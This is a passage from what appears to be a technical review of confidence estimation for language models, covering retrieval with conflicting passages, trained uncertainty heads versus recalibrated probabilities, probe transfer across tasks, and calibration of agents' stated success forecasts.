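Fadeeva and colleagues tested this problem by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. AlignScore alone then ranked answers slightly worse than chance, with a prediction-rejection ratio of −0.028. FRANQ reached 0.478, compared with 0.447 for semantic entropy. But for this test they replaced semantic entropy, FRANQ's usual estimate for supported answers, with the probability the model gives the answer without the passages. If the model learned 1889 in training, that estimate might be 0.30 instead of 0.95, which would lower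 the confidence in 1899 to about 0.31.

This version can therefore detect a false passage that no other passage contradicts, provided the model has already learned the correct information. It is less useful for claims about things the model never learned, since their probability without the passages may be low whether they are true or false. An operator would also have to suspect that the sources were unreliable before choosing this version.

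### Turning disagreement into uncertainty

Another passage can sometimes reveal an error that the model can't detect from memory. *EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) therefore compares the retrieved passages with one another before the model answers.

A small language model first lists the $M$ different answers that the passages propose, merging those that differ only in wording. It then gives each passage $i$ an evidence score $e_{ij}$ of zero or more for each answer $j$. The scores become beliefs $b_{ij}$ and a leftover uncertainty $u_i$:

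$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{S_i}, \qquad u_i = \frac{M}{S_i}, \qquad S_i = M + \sum_j e_{ij}$$

These quantities come from subjective logic, a way of reasoning with incomplete evidence. For each passage, they add up to 1. Disbelief in an answer is the total belief in the other answers. An irrelevant passage gives no evidence for any answer, so its uncertainty is 1 and its disbelief is 0.

To combine passages $a$ and $b$, the method calculates their conflict $K$, their compatible support $n_j$ for each answer, and the uncertainty they share, $h$:

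$$K = \sum_{r \ne s} b_{ar}b_{bs}, \qquad n_j = b_{aj}b_{bj} + b_{aj}u_b + u_a b_{bj}, \qquad h = u_a u_b$$

These also add up to 1. An older method, Dempster's rule, discards $K$ and scales up the rest, which can hide severe disagreement. EvidentialRAG instead turns a share $\lambda$ of the conflict into uncertainty and divides what remains among the answers in proportion to their support:

$$u_{ab} = h + \lambda K, \qquad b_{ab,j} = (1-u_{ab})\,\frac{n_j}{\sum_\ell n_\ell}$$

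Hossain and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.6$ using validation data. The system adds further passages one at a time and uses the largest final belief as its confidence estimate. It answers directly if the final uncertainty is below 0.35, declines to answer if the uncertainty is at least 0.65, and otherwise reports that the sources disagree.

#### Strong sources that disagree and weak sources that agree

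The example question is which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours, and the two candidates are Seti I and Ramesses II. The table compares the case where two strong sources disagree and the case where two weak sources agree.

| | Strong sources disagree | Weak sources agree |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from each source | 18 for Seti I; 18 for Ramesses II | 2 for Seti I; 2 for Seti I |
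| Belief and uncertainty in each source | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Conflict $K$ | 0.81 | 0 |
| Combined uncertainty | 0.496 | 0.25 |
| Combined belief in Seti I | 0.252 | 0.75 |
| Combined belief in Ramesses II | 0.252 | 0 |
| Response | Reports the disagreement | Answers "Seti I" |

Dempster's rule would give the strong sources a combined uncertainty of only 0.05, even though they contradict each other. The new rule handles this conflict more sensibly.

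However, its results can depend heavily on the order of the passages, which in practice comes from a reranker. Suppose two strong sources support Seti I and one supports Ramesses II. If the system first combines the two sources that agree, the confidence is 0.43 and the uncertainty is 0.54, so it reports a disagreement. If the dissenting source comes second, the confidence is 0.79 and the uncertainty is 0.19, so it answers directly.

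The formulas also treat sources as independent, so five copies of one weak page would give a belief of $1 - 0.5^5 \approx 0.97$, whether or not the page was true. A single strong but false source that nothing contradicts gets a belief of 0.9 in this example, and adding irrelevant passages doesn't lower it. If every relevant passage is wrong, the correct answer isn't among the candidates. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the method treats all retrieved passages as equally reliable and suggest adding source credibility in future work.

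#### Results on conflicting evidence

The main test uses part of CRAG, a set of factual questions for retrieval systems. In this part, the retrieved evidence is unreliable or contradictory. Corrective RAG, the strongest competitor, checks the quality of the search results and takes corrective action if they look poor. A response counts as a hallucination if it contains any unsupported or contradicted claim.

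| System | Hallucinations | Conflicts reported | Abstentions | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages placed in the prompt | 68.4% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 0.245 |
| Self-RAG | 52.1% | 28.4% | 18.4% | 0.182 |
| Corrective RAG | 45.3% | 35.2% | 25.1% | 0.154 |
| EvidentialRAG | 34.8% | 51.2% | 39.2% | 0.122 |

Some of the fall in hallucinations probably comes from answering less often. The system abstained 14 percentage points more often than Corrective RAG and hallucinated 10.5 points less often. But on MuSiQue questions, whose passages don't conflict, it abstained less often than Corrective RAG (5.2% versus 12.5%), and its accuracy was only 0.7 points lower.

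Raising the two thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80 reduced abstentions from 39.2% to 28.4%, as expected, but also reduced hallucinations from 34.8% to 32.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that the system uses uncertainty to withhold unreliable answers. If the withheld answers had been especially unreliable, giving more of them should have increased hallucinations.

The differences in ECE between systems are also hard to interpret, because Hossain and colleagues define confidence only for EvidentialRAG. Comparing values of $\lambda$ within the same system is more informative. ECE was 0.182 when none of the conflict became uncertainty and 0.122 at $\lambda = 0.6$. But turning conflict into uncertainty lowers confidence, which tends to improve calibration on questions with deliberately poor evidence. The study reports no AUROC, so it doesn't show that confidence fell more for wrong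 answers than for right ones.

### Training a model to doubt conflicting passages

EvidentialRAG calculates a score from the passages without changing the model's weights. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to compare the passages and state its own confidence. They called the method NAACL in an earlier version of the paper.

They first measured the effect of bad passages on an untrained Llama-3.1-8B. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three kinds: irrelevant passages, passages on the right topic that didn't contain the answer, and false passages that supported a wrong answer. The table shows results averaged over four question sets. The ranges cover different positions of the correct passage in the prompt.

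| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passage only | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| Correct passage and two on the right topic | 0.139–0.145 | 0.574–0.590 |
| Correct passage and two irrelevant | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| Correct passage and two false | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

On the two question sets that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, adding passages that were irrelevant, or related but unhelpful, raised the model's average confidence. With false passages, its confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. The large rise in ECE therefore comes mostly from less accurate answers.

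The last row shows the results when the sources were false and nothing contradicted them. The model gave mostly wrong answers with high confidence, and it tended to be more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones.

#### Three rules and 2,000 examples

Liu and colleagues propose three rules:

- **Conflict independence.** If passages contradict each other, the answer and confidence should be about what the model would give without any passages.
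- **Noise invariance.** Adding irrelevant passages should not change the answer or the confidence.
- **Parametric fallback.** If no passage helps, the model should answer from memory.

The training questions came from HotpotQA, and each came with three passages. Some prompts paired the correct passage with at least one false one, some paired it with harmless noise, and some had no useful passage. The model being trained wrote 16 responses to each prompt. It had to judge each passage and the group as a whole before giving an answer and its confidence in that answer.

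Filters then removed responses with a faulty format, a wrong judgement about the passages or no sign of applying the rules. Of the remaining responses to each question, the researchers kept the one with the lowest Brier score. After balancing the three kinds of prompt, they had 1,945 of the original 96,000 responses left and fine-tuned the model on these with LoRA.

Selecting the response with the best Brier score after grading doesn't reward honesty the way a Brier reward does. Suppose a model that is right half the time states a confidence of 0.5 in 15 responses and 0.9 in another that happens to be right. The penalty is 0.25 for each response that states 0.5 and only 0.01 for the one that states 0.9, so the filter keeps the response with exaggerated confidence. This may be one reason the trained models remain poorly calibrated.

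#### ECE and AUROC before and after training

The first two columns of results use passages written by Gemini, and the other two use real search results from Contriever. All figures are averages over the same four question sets.

| Model | ECE, written passages | AUROC, written passages | ECE, real search | AUROC, real search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.411 to 0.266 | 0.605 to 0.751 | 0.472 to 0.193 | 0.616 to 0.812 |
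| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.366 to 0.264 | 0.730 to 0.768 | 0.517 to 0.306 | 0.615 to 0.695 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.407 to 0.311 | 0.657 to 0.679 | 0.429 to 0.286 | 0.684 to 0.685 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.437 to 0.344 | 0.654 to 0.723 | 0.548 to 0.415 | 0.609 to 0.640 |

With the written passages, ECE fell by an average of 10.9 percentage points. AUROC rose for every model, so training improved discrimination as well as calibration. But for the distilled Llama model with real search, almost all of the improvement was in calibration. An ECE between 0.19 and 0.42 is still too high for anyone to use the stated confidences as probabilities.

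Learning to reason about the passages appears to help, since training on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning was less effective and made calibration worse for both DeepSeek models. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered ECE but also lowered AUROC for three of the four models. After the full training, three models were one or two points more accurate with the written passages, while Llama-3.1-8B was about five points less accurate.

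In one test question about *The Simpsons*, the correct passage names the planet Rigel VII and two false passages name other planets. The untrained Llama picks a wrong planet with 80% confidence. After training, it detects the contradiction and lowers its confidence to 10%.

The conflict rule might not help if all three passages named the same wrong planet. In training, every prompt with a false passage also contained the correct one, so the model learned to recognise false passages by the disagreement they caused. Without that disagreement, a false passage looks just like a useful one. The rule can also reduce accuracy when most of the sources are right, because a single false passage can make the model disregard several correct ones and rely on its own less accurate memory.

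### Rewarding refusals when answers are unreliable

A model might also learn when to refuse from its own record of right and wrong answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, sample a group of responses to each question and its documents, then train the model with GRPO. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the average probability of its tokens, the reward for answering is

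$$R_{\text{answer}} = 2y - 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c-y)^2$$

A wrong answer earns −1.125 if its average token probability is 0.5 and −1.405 if it is 0.9. The last term resembles the Brier penalty in RLCR, but it uses the answer's token probabilities instead of a stated confidence.

The reward for "I don't know" depends on how the other responses to the same question turned out. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right when it answers. Starting from a uniform prior, $C$ right and $W$ wrong answers give

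$$p \sim \text{Beta}(1+C,\,1+W), \qquad R_{\text{refuse}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(2P(p < 0.5) - 1\bigr)$$

If one of six answers is right, the probability that $p$ is below 0.5 is about 0.94, and refusing earns 0.44. If five of the six are right, refusing earns −0.44, which discourages the model from refusing questions it can usually answer.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method reduced mean ECE by 30.8% across two models and three question sets. They calculate ECE only on the questions the model answers, so some of the reduction could come from the model refusing questions on which it used to be overconfident.

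Training grades responses against reference answers rather than the document, so refusing earns a high reward when a false document misleads most of the responses to a question. Users' questions have no reference answers, so the trained model can avoid the error only if the false document conflicts with its memory or resembles documents that misled it during training.

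## Whether dedicated outputs beat recalibrated probabilities on equal terms

Many of the calibration gains described so far come from comparing a method trained on graded answers with raw scores, which use no graded answers. A few hundred of the same answers would often be enough to fit a recalibration map to the raw scores, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain comes from a better signal and how much from the labels.

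### What a fair comparison requires

Let $L(s)$ be the average log loss of a raw score $s$, $L(\text{head})$ that of a trained head, and $H(y \mid s)$ the lowest log loss that any map of $s$ can reach. The head's apparent advantage then splits into two parts:

$$L(s) - L(\text{head}) = \bigl[L(s) - H(y \mid s)\bigr] + \bigl[H(y \mid s) - L(\text{head})\bigr]$$

The first bracket is the error in the raw score that a good enough recalibration map would remove. Only the second bracket measures the head's advantage over the recalibrated score, and it can be negative. Estimator A, from the ten-answer example at the start, had a log loss of 0.857 before Platt scaling and 0.017 after it. A head with a log loss of 0.30 would be far better than the raw score but much worse than the recalibrated one.

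A comparison on equal terms would therefore work like this:

1. Give both sides the same graded answers, and keep some back for testing.
2. Use these answers to train the head and to choose the best untrained score, since the choice between sequence probability and P(True), for example, also affects the result.
3. Fit the same kind of map to both. It should be able to shift scores as well as stretch them, as Platt scaling does.
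4. Report discrimination and calibration separately, along with the Brier score or log loss of a constant.
5. Repeat the test on unfamiliar tasks without changing the head or the maps.

The third step does not change ranking measures such as AUROC, so studies that report only these measures can still compare discrimination fairly.

### How the original studies made their comparisons

The table covers the main methods from earlier sections. "Ranking only" means the study's main results contain no calibration measure, so recalibrating the baselines would not have changed those results.

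| Method and study | What it reads | Labels | Extra cost per answer | Metrics | Baselines recalibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model scores the answer (Tan and colleagues) | Base model's token probabilities | None | One pass of the base model | ECE, Brier | Yes, with a temperature |
| P(IK) (Kadavath and colleagues) | Hidden state after the question | 30 graded samples per question | One pass over the question | AUROC, Brier | No; compares heads with each other |
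| Calibration-tuning (Kapoor and colleagues) | Question and answer, through an adapter | About 20,000 graded answers | One short pass | ECE, AUROC | Yes, with a temperature |
| Claim-level head (Shelmanov and colleagues) | Attention and token probabilities | 57,671 claims labelled by GPT-4o | 4.9% more time, plus claim extraction | PR-AUC | Ranking only |
| Entity probes (Obeso and colleagues) | Hidden states | Entities labelled using web search | Very little | AUROC | Ranking only |
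| RLCR (Damani and colleagues) | The model's own reasoning | Reference answers to 20,000 questions | A written analysis | AUROC, ECE, Brier | No |
| Stated confidence (Guo, Gu and colleagues) | The model's own reasoning | Reference answers | A few tokens | ECE, Brier, log loss | Yes, with a temperature |
| Document-based correction (Soudani and colleagues) | Sampled answers and documents | 300 graded questions per dataset | Ten samples, an answer without documents and support checks | AUROC | Ranking only |
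| Passage Utility (Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata) | Question and each passage | Up to nearly 200,000 graded answers | Five passes of a small model | AUROC, accuracy after rejection | Ranking only |
| CalibRAG (Jang and colleagues) | Question and each document | Graded decisions by a simulated reader | 20 passes of an 8-billion-parameter model | AUROC, ECE, Brier | No |
| FRANQ (Fadeeva and colleagues) | Token probabilities with and without passages | Graded claims | One more pass and a support check | PR-AUC, ECE | Mostly no |

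Seven of these studies report a calibration measure, and three of those compare their method with recalibrated scores. Calibration-tuning is the only uncertainty head among the three. No temperature-scaled baseline in that study matched it on both calibration and discrimination, so the study is the strongest evidence for uncertainty heads from their own designers. But the models were from 2023 and 2024, and a recalibration map that can shift scores as well as scale them would have been a harder test.

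### Trained and untrained scores side by side

Kang and colleagues' October 2025 survey is a useful check on these results because it covers many methods and compares trained and untrained scores on the same questions. The trained scores were SAPLMA, which reads hidden states, and LARS, which learns from the text of the answer and its token probabilities. LARS doesn't need hidden states, so it also works on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model. Some of the survey's authors also developed LARS, so the comparison is not fully independent. The table gives the AUROC of the best trained score, which was LARS in every case, and of the best score that needs no labels.

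| Questions | LLaMA-3 8B: trained / untrained | GPT-4o-mini: trained / untrained |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.861 / 0.809 | 0.852 / 0.836 |
| GSM8K | 0.834 / 0.768 | 0.840 / 0.933 |
| Claims in biographies | 0.677 / 0.698 | 0.640 / 0.717 |

With 1,000 trivia questions, the lead of 0.016 for GPT-4o-mini could easily be due to chance, but the leads for LLaMA on trivia and maths are probably real. The 0.933 comes from a method that uses other language models. Excluding that method, the best untrained method for GPT-4o-mini on GSM8K is P(True), which scores 0.833, about the same as LARS.

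On biographies, asking each of the two models for its confidence worked best. Obeso and colleagues found the opposite on long text, but they had also trained their probes on long text, which may explain much of the disagreement. The survey compares only rankings, and its results don't include plain sequence probability.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) come closer to the standard above in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, because they include a Platt-scaled sequence probability and also measure calibration. They tested ten methods on eleven models, the largest with 123 billion parameters. The results below are averages over the models. Boosted probability is an untrained score that raises a token's probability when the model had several strong candidates for it.

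| Method | Trained on grades? | SciQ: AUROC / ECE / Brier | PopQA: AUROC / ECE / Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | No | 0.68 / 0.08 / 0.15 | 0.84 / 0.39 / 0.31 |
| Sequence probability, Platt-scaled | Map only | 0.68 / 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.84 / 0.28 / 0.25 |
| Boosted probability | No | 0.73 / 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.86 / 0.58 / 0.51 |
| P(True) | No | 0.73 / 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.33 / 0.32 |
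| P(IK) | Yes | 0.68 / 0.06 / 0.15 | 0.82 / 0.08 / 0.16 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.75 / 0.15 / 0.17 | 0.88 / 0.14 / 0.15 |
| Separate classifier | Yes | 0.60 / 0.10 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.09 / 0.17 |

SAPLMA ranks answers best on both datasets, but its lead over boosted probability is only 0.02. P(IK), which takes only the question as input, ranks them no better than plain sequence probability does.

The heads' advantage in calibration looks enormous on PopQA, where P(IK) has an ECE of 0.08 and the Platt-scaled score has 0.28. However, something seems to be wrong with the map. Platt scaling chooses the shift $b$ that minimises log loss, and setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

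$$\sum_i (q_i - y_i) = 0$$

so on the answers used for fitting, mean confidence equals accuracy. Predicting a constant equal to the accuracy never has a Brier score above 0.25. The Platt-scaled score reaches 0.25 on PopQA despite an AUROC of 0.84, which a map fitted to similar answers should easily beat. On SciQ, the map even made ECE slightly worse.

A single map fitted to all four of the study's datasets would explain this, because it would leave the model overconfident on the hardest one. A head trained on the same mixture has an advantage because it can distinguish between kinds of question. This helps if users ask the same mixture of questions, but the gap of 0.20 is weak evidence of how a head compares with a map fitted to PopQA alone.

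A third benchmark, *From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by training a linear head on each of 19 signals, including sequence probability, perplexity, entropy, attention and hidden states. For a signal that is a single number, a linear head is the same as Platt scaling, so this training also recalibrated ordinary scores, using the same labels as the other heads.

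Across models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, heads that used raw hidden states or attention were hard to beat on new questions from familiar datasets. This supports the claim that internal signals contain information about correctness that a single output score loses. But adding sequence probability or entropy to the hidden states raised AUROC, so heads that use only hidden states also miss some information in ordinary outputs. Larger networks improved the weaker signals but added little to the strong ones.

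### Heads on tasks they were not trained for

A head can learn which features go with right answers in one dataset, then fail on another where those features mean something else. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), by Hadas Orgad and colleagues, found that trained probes rarely beat untrained scores on unfamiliar data, according to a later paper Orgad co-wrote. Levinstein and Herrmann found in the same year that probes failed on sentences containing negations.

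Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in the later paper, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*. They trained more than 2,000 probes, each on 1,800 examples, and made the training data less and less similar to the test questions. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for short answers, with Llama-3.1-8B first and Gemma-2-9B second.

| Score | Same dataset | Several other datasets, some from the same task | One other dataset, same task | Several datasets, different task | One dataset, different task |
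|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 / 0.58 | 0.46 / 0.35 | 0.26 / 0.11 | 0.35 / 0.30 | 0.32 / 0.21 |
| Shelmanov head, one layer | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.17 / 0.34 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.16 / −0.11 | 0.08 / 0.16 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 / 0.34 | 0.00 / −0.05 | −0.03 / 0.09 | −0.13 / −0.04 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 | 0.57 / 0.64 |

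Sequence probability has the same score in every column because it uses no training data. On familiar datasets, the best head in the table beats it by only 0.06 for Llama and 0.02 for Gemma. On unfamiliar ones, every head does much worse than sequence probability. Of all the trained methods in the study, including several that use sequence probability as an input, only one beat it on short answers in any unfamiliar setting, by 0.59 to 0.57.

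For long answers, by contrast, sequence probability was useless even on familiar data, with ratios of −0.01 and −0.10. SAPLMA reached 0.32 for both models when trained on the same dataset, but no method exceeded 0.12 on unfamiliar data. Most results use AlignScore to compare each answer with a reference, which made performance on unfamiliar data look somewhat worse than it was. When a large language model graded Llama's long answers instead, SAPLMA scored 0.08 to 0.14 on unfamiliar data.

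These results don't directly contradict the claim-level tests by Shelmanov and colleagues, whose head transferred from biographies to seven other topics. Those tests changed the topic but kept the same format and labelling process. Stacey and colleagues retrained the head on far fewer examples and scored whole answers. They found similar results with two and four times as much training data, but even those sets were much smaller than the 57,671 claims used to train the original head.

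Linear probes trained on each new dataset work well, so hidden states still contain information about correctness, but they relate to correctness differently across datasets. Stacey and colleagues show this by projecting the states onto two dimensions that predict correctness in the training data. Right and wrong answers are partly separate when the training and test data match, but largely overlap when the probe was trained on another task.

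The choice of layer matters much more under these conditions than on familiar data. In a smaller set of tests, averaged over both models, a last-layer probe scored 0.52 on familiar data and a middle-layer probe scored 0.58. When the probes were trained on a different task, those scores fell to −0.05 and 0.25. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) also found that probes trained on code transferred worse to errors in ordinary text when they read higher layers. Kapoor and colleagues' frozen probe read the last layer, which may partly explain why it failed to transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions.

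*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports that a probe that reads all layers together works in domains missing from its training data, contrary to the view that heads transfer badly. But the paper compares the probe with other trained probes in those domains, so the result doesn't show that it beats an untrained score.

Srey and colleagues also found a clear drop in performance on unfamiliar datasets, especially when the type of task changed. Raw hidden states and attention lost much of their advantage. More compact signals, such as the ten highest token probabilities from the model's ordinary outputs, held up better. A head trained on these probabilities falls between dedicated outputs and post-hoc methods, because it uses labels to learn how to combine outputs that post-hoc methods normally combine with a fixed formula.

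These results don't show that post-hoc probabilities stay calibrated on new tasks, because the prediction-rejection ratio measures only ranking. A recalibration map fitted on one dataset can also fail on another, as Tan and colleagues found with temperatures fitted on other datasets. An unfamiliar task can therefore miscalibrate the probabilities from both approaches, but it is more likely to worsen a dedicated head's ranking than that of post-hoc probabilities.

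### Confidence under rewording

A user who gets a confidence of 0.8 for an answer would be surprised to see 0.6 after changing "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". Xia and colleagues measured such changes by pairing each question with ten versions of the instructions. For each question, they took the standard deviation of the confidence over the versions that produced an equivalent answer. Their robustness score is 1 minus the average of these standard deviations.

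They also measured sensitivity, which is how much more confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Higher values are better for both measures.

| Method | Robustness: SciQ / PopQA | Sensitivity: SciQ / PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.17 / 0.20 |
| Sequence probability, Platt-scaled | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.04 / 0.04 |
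| P(True) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.18 / 0.25 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 |
| P(IK) | 0.98 / 0.97 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| SAPLMA | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.21 / 0.10 |

Most methods are fairly steady. SAPLMA is the least steady in the table. Its robustness of 0.89 on SciQ corresponds to a typical variation of about 0.11, which is enough to move many answers across a threshold. Rewording the question itself might have a larger effect, but this test doesn't cover it.

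Robustness and sensitivity both depend on how widely a method spreads its scores. If a recalibration map squeezes every confidence into the range 0.4 to 0.5, both the variation and the differences between answers shrink. On SciQ, Platt scaling raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99 and cut sensitivity from 0.17 to 0.04, but left the ranking of answers unchanged. The higher robustness therefore doesn't show that the underlying signal became more reliable.

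The zero for P(IK) is expected because P(IK) scores the question before there is an answer. Xia and colleagues also simulated an estimator that uses only the difficulty of each question, and it reached an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. An estimator can therefore do well on the usual metrics while being completely insensitive to the answer.

### Stated confidence in agents

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, such as searching for a document, reading it and deciding what to look up next. A single confidence estimate at the end may come too late, because the agent may already have taken a wrong action. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) had agents state at every step the probability that they would eventually succeed. They compared these probabilities with a simple baseline, a logistic regression whose only input is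 the number of steps the agent has taken.

The first task was 300 HotpotQA questions, with at most six steps each. The second was ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores with a limit of 50 steps. ECE here is calculated over every step, by comparing the stated probability with whether the whole task succeeded.

| Estimate | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B: ECE / AUROC | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B: ECE / AUROC | ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B: ECE / AUROC |
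|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of success | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.650 / 0.293 |
| The same after isotonic regression | 0.028 / 0.588 | 0.008 / 0.549 | under 0.001 / 0.498 |
| Product of confidences in each step | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.093 / 0.662 |
| Number of steps taken | 0.046 / 0.562 | 0.021 / 0.755 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

On the household tasks, the number of steps predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast on both measures, because failing runs tend to continue until they hit the limit. Llama's forecast ranked runs worse than chance, since runs with higher stated confidence were more likely to fail.

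Recalibration fixed the average error in every case but barely improved the ranking. The Llama result is an extreme example. An isotonic map can't reverse the order of the scores, so the best fit gave nearly every step the same value. Successful runs account for 11% of the steps, and always predicting 0.11 gives a Brier score of $0.11 \times 0.89 \approx 0.098$, the same as the recalibrated forecast's. That forecast has the lowest ECE in the table even though it is uninformative.

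An average over all steps can also hide errors that cancel out. On HotpotQA, the stated probability was 0.096 too low in the early steps and 0.286 too high in the late ones. Using one recalibration map for all steps reduced overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A monitor that stops failing agents needs accurate probabilities in those late steps. A separate map for each stage might help, as it might with Chhikara's additions of evidence, but late steps are rare, so they provide few graded examples.

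Lin and colleagues also ran the HotpotQA test on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It succeeded more often than Qwen (71.7% against 65.7%), but its ECE was 0.248, twice Qwen's, and it was overconfident at every step. Its stated probabilities still ranked runs better than the step count did, though the step count was no better than chance on such short runs.

The experiments include no trained head, so they can't tell us whether one would do better. But the results show that a head for agents should have to beat a step count fitted on the same runs, because it could otherwise score well just by detecting that a run is long.

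### The replies from each side

Heads do better on new tasks when they are trained on broader data, so their supporters can argue that narrow training causes most of the failures there. P(IK) improved on every test when Kadavath and colleagues trained it on four tasks instead of one. In tests by Stacey and colleagues, SAPLMA on Llama scored 0.26 after training on one other dataset from the same task and 0.46 after training on the same number of examples from a mixture, which was still 0.11 below sequence probability.

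The case for broad training is stronger for long text, where sequence probability is a weak baseline. Srey and colleagues trained heads on short-answer, yes/no and multiple-choice datasets, then applied them to individual claims in long texts on topics such as biographies, books and landmarks. Results varied between settings, but heads that read compact signals were competitive with heads trained on limited labels from the long texts and with scores based on repeated sampling.

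Getting labels is also less of an obstacle than it once seemed. Srey and colleagues got useful discrimination from 128 to 256 graded answers, and adding more improved the best signals only modestly. They used a language model as the grader, and its labels produced better heads than labels based on word overlap. A recalibration map needs graded answers too. In the agent study, 25 graded runs improved the calibration of the stated forecast in about three quarters of repeated trials, and 200 did so almost always. An operator who has already graded 200 answers to fit a map could train a small head on them with little extra work, if the operator can access the model's internals and users keep asking similar questions.

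Supporters of recalibrated probabilities reply that an untrained score can still rank a new model's answers immediately, even if its calibration map needs refitting, whereas a head usually needs retraining. But Obeso and colleagues found that a probe on one model could assess another model's text with little loss in performance, so an operator could avoid retraining by keeping an old model and its head to check the new model's answers. That requires running a second model, and a head trained on an older model's errors may miss those of a stronger one.

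Combining the two approaches can also help. Stacey and colleagues propose a method that measures how far an answer's hidden states lie from the training data. It combines SAPLMA with sequence probability for familiar answers and relies more on sequence probability as the distance grows. On short answers from familiar datasets, it scored 0.66 for Llama and 0.67 for Gemma, better than either SAPLMA or sequence probability alone. On the tasks furthest from the training data, it matched sequence probability, at 0.57 for Llama and 0.64 for Gemma. It didn't help on long answers, because sequence probability was not useful there. It also ranks each answer against the whole test set, so a live system would need a reference set of earlier answers.

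### Large and closed models

None of these comparisons includes a correctness head on a large model released in 2026. The newest model with trained heads, Qwen-3.5-9B, is small, and the larger models tested, such as Llama 3.3 70B, are older. The comparisons therefore don't show whether heads still add much when a model's own outputs are better, or whether a head's ranking transfers more reliably in larger models, as Kadavath and colleagues found for P(IK) in 2022.

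Outsiders can't read the hidden states of closed models, so they can test only methods that use text or whatever token probabilities the company provides, as in the LARS results on GPT-4o-mini and the stated forecasts from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can read the internals of their own models, and Google has trained probes on Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that these probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of several turns. The probes are meant to detect misuse, so this is only indirect evidence about estimating confidence in answers, but an uncertainty head would also have to handle long inputs and repeated turns in an agent or a system that retrieves many documents.
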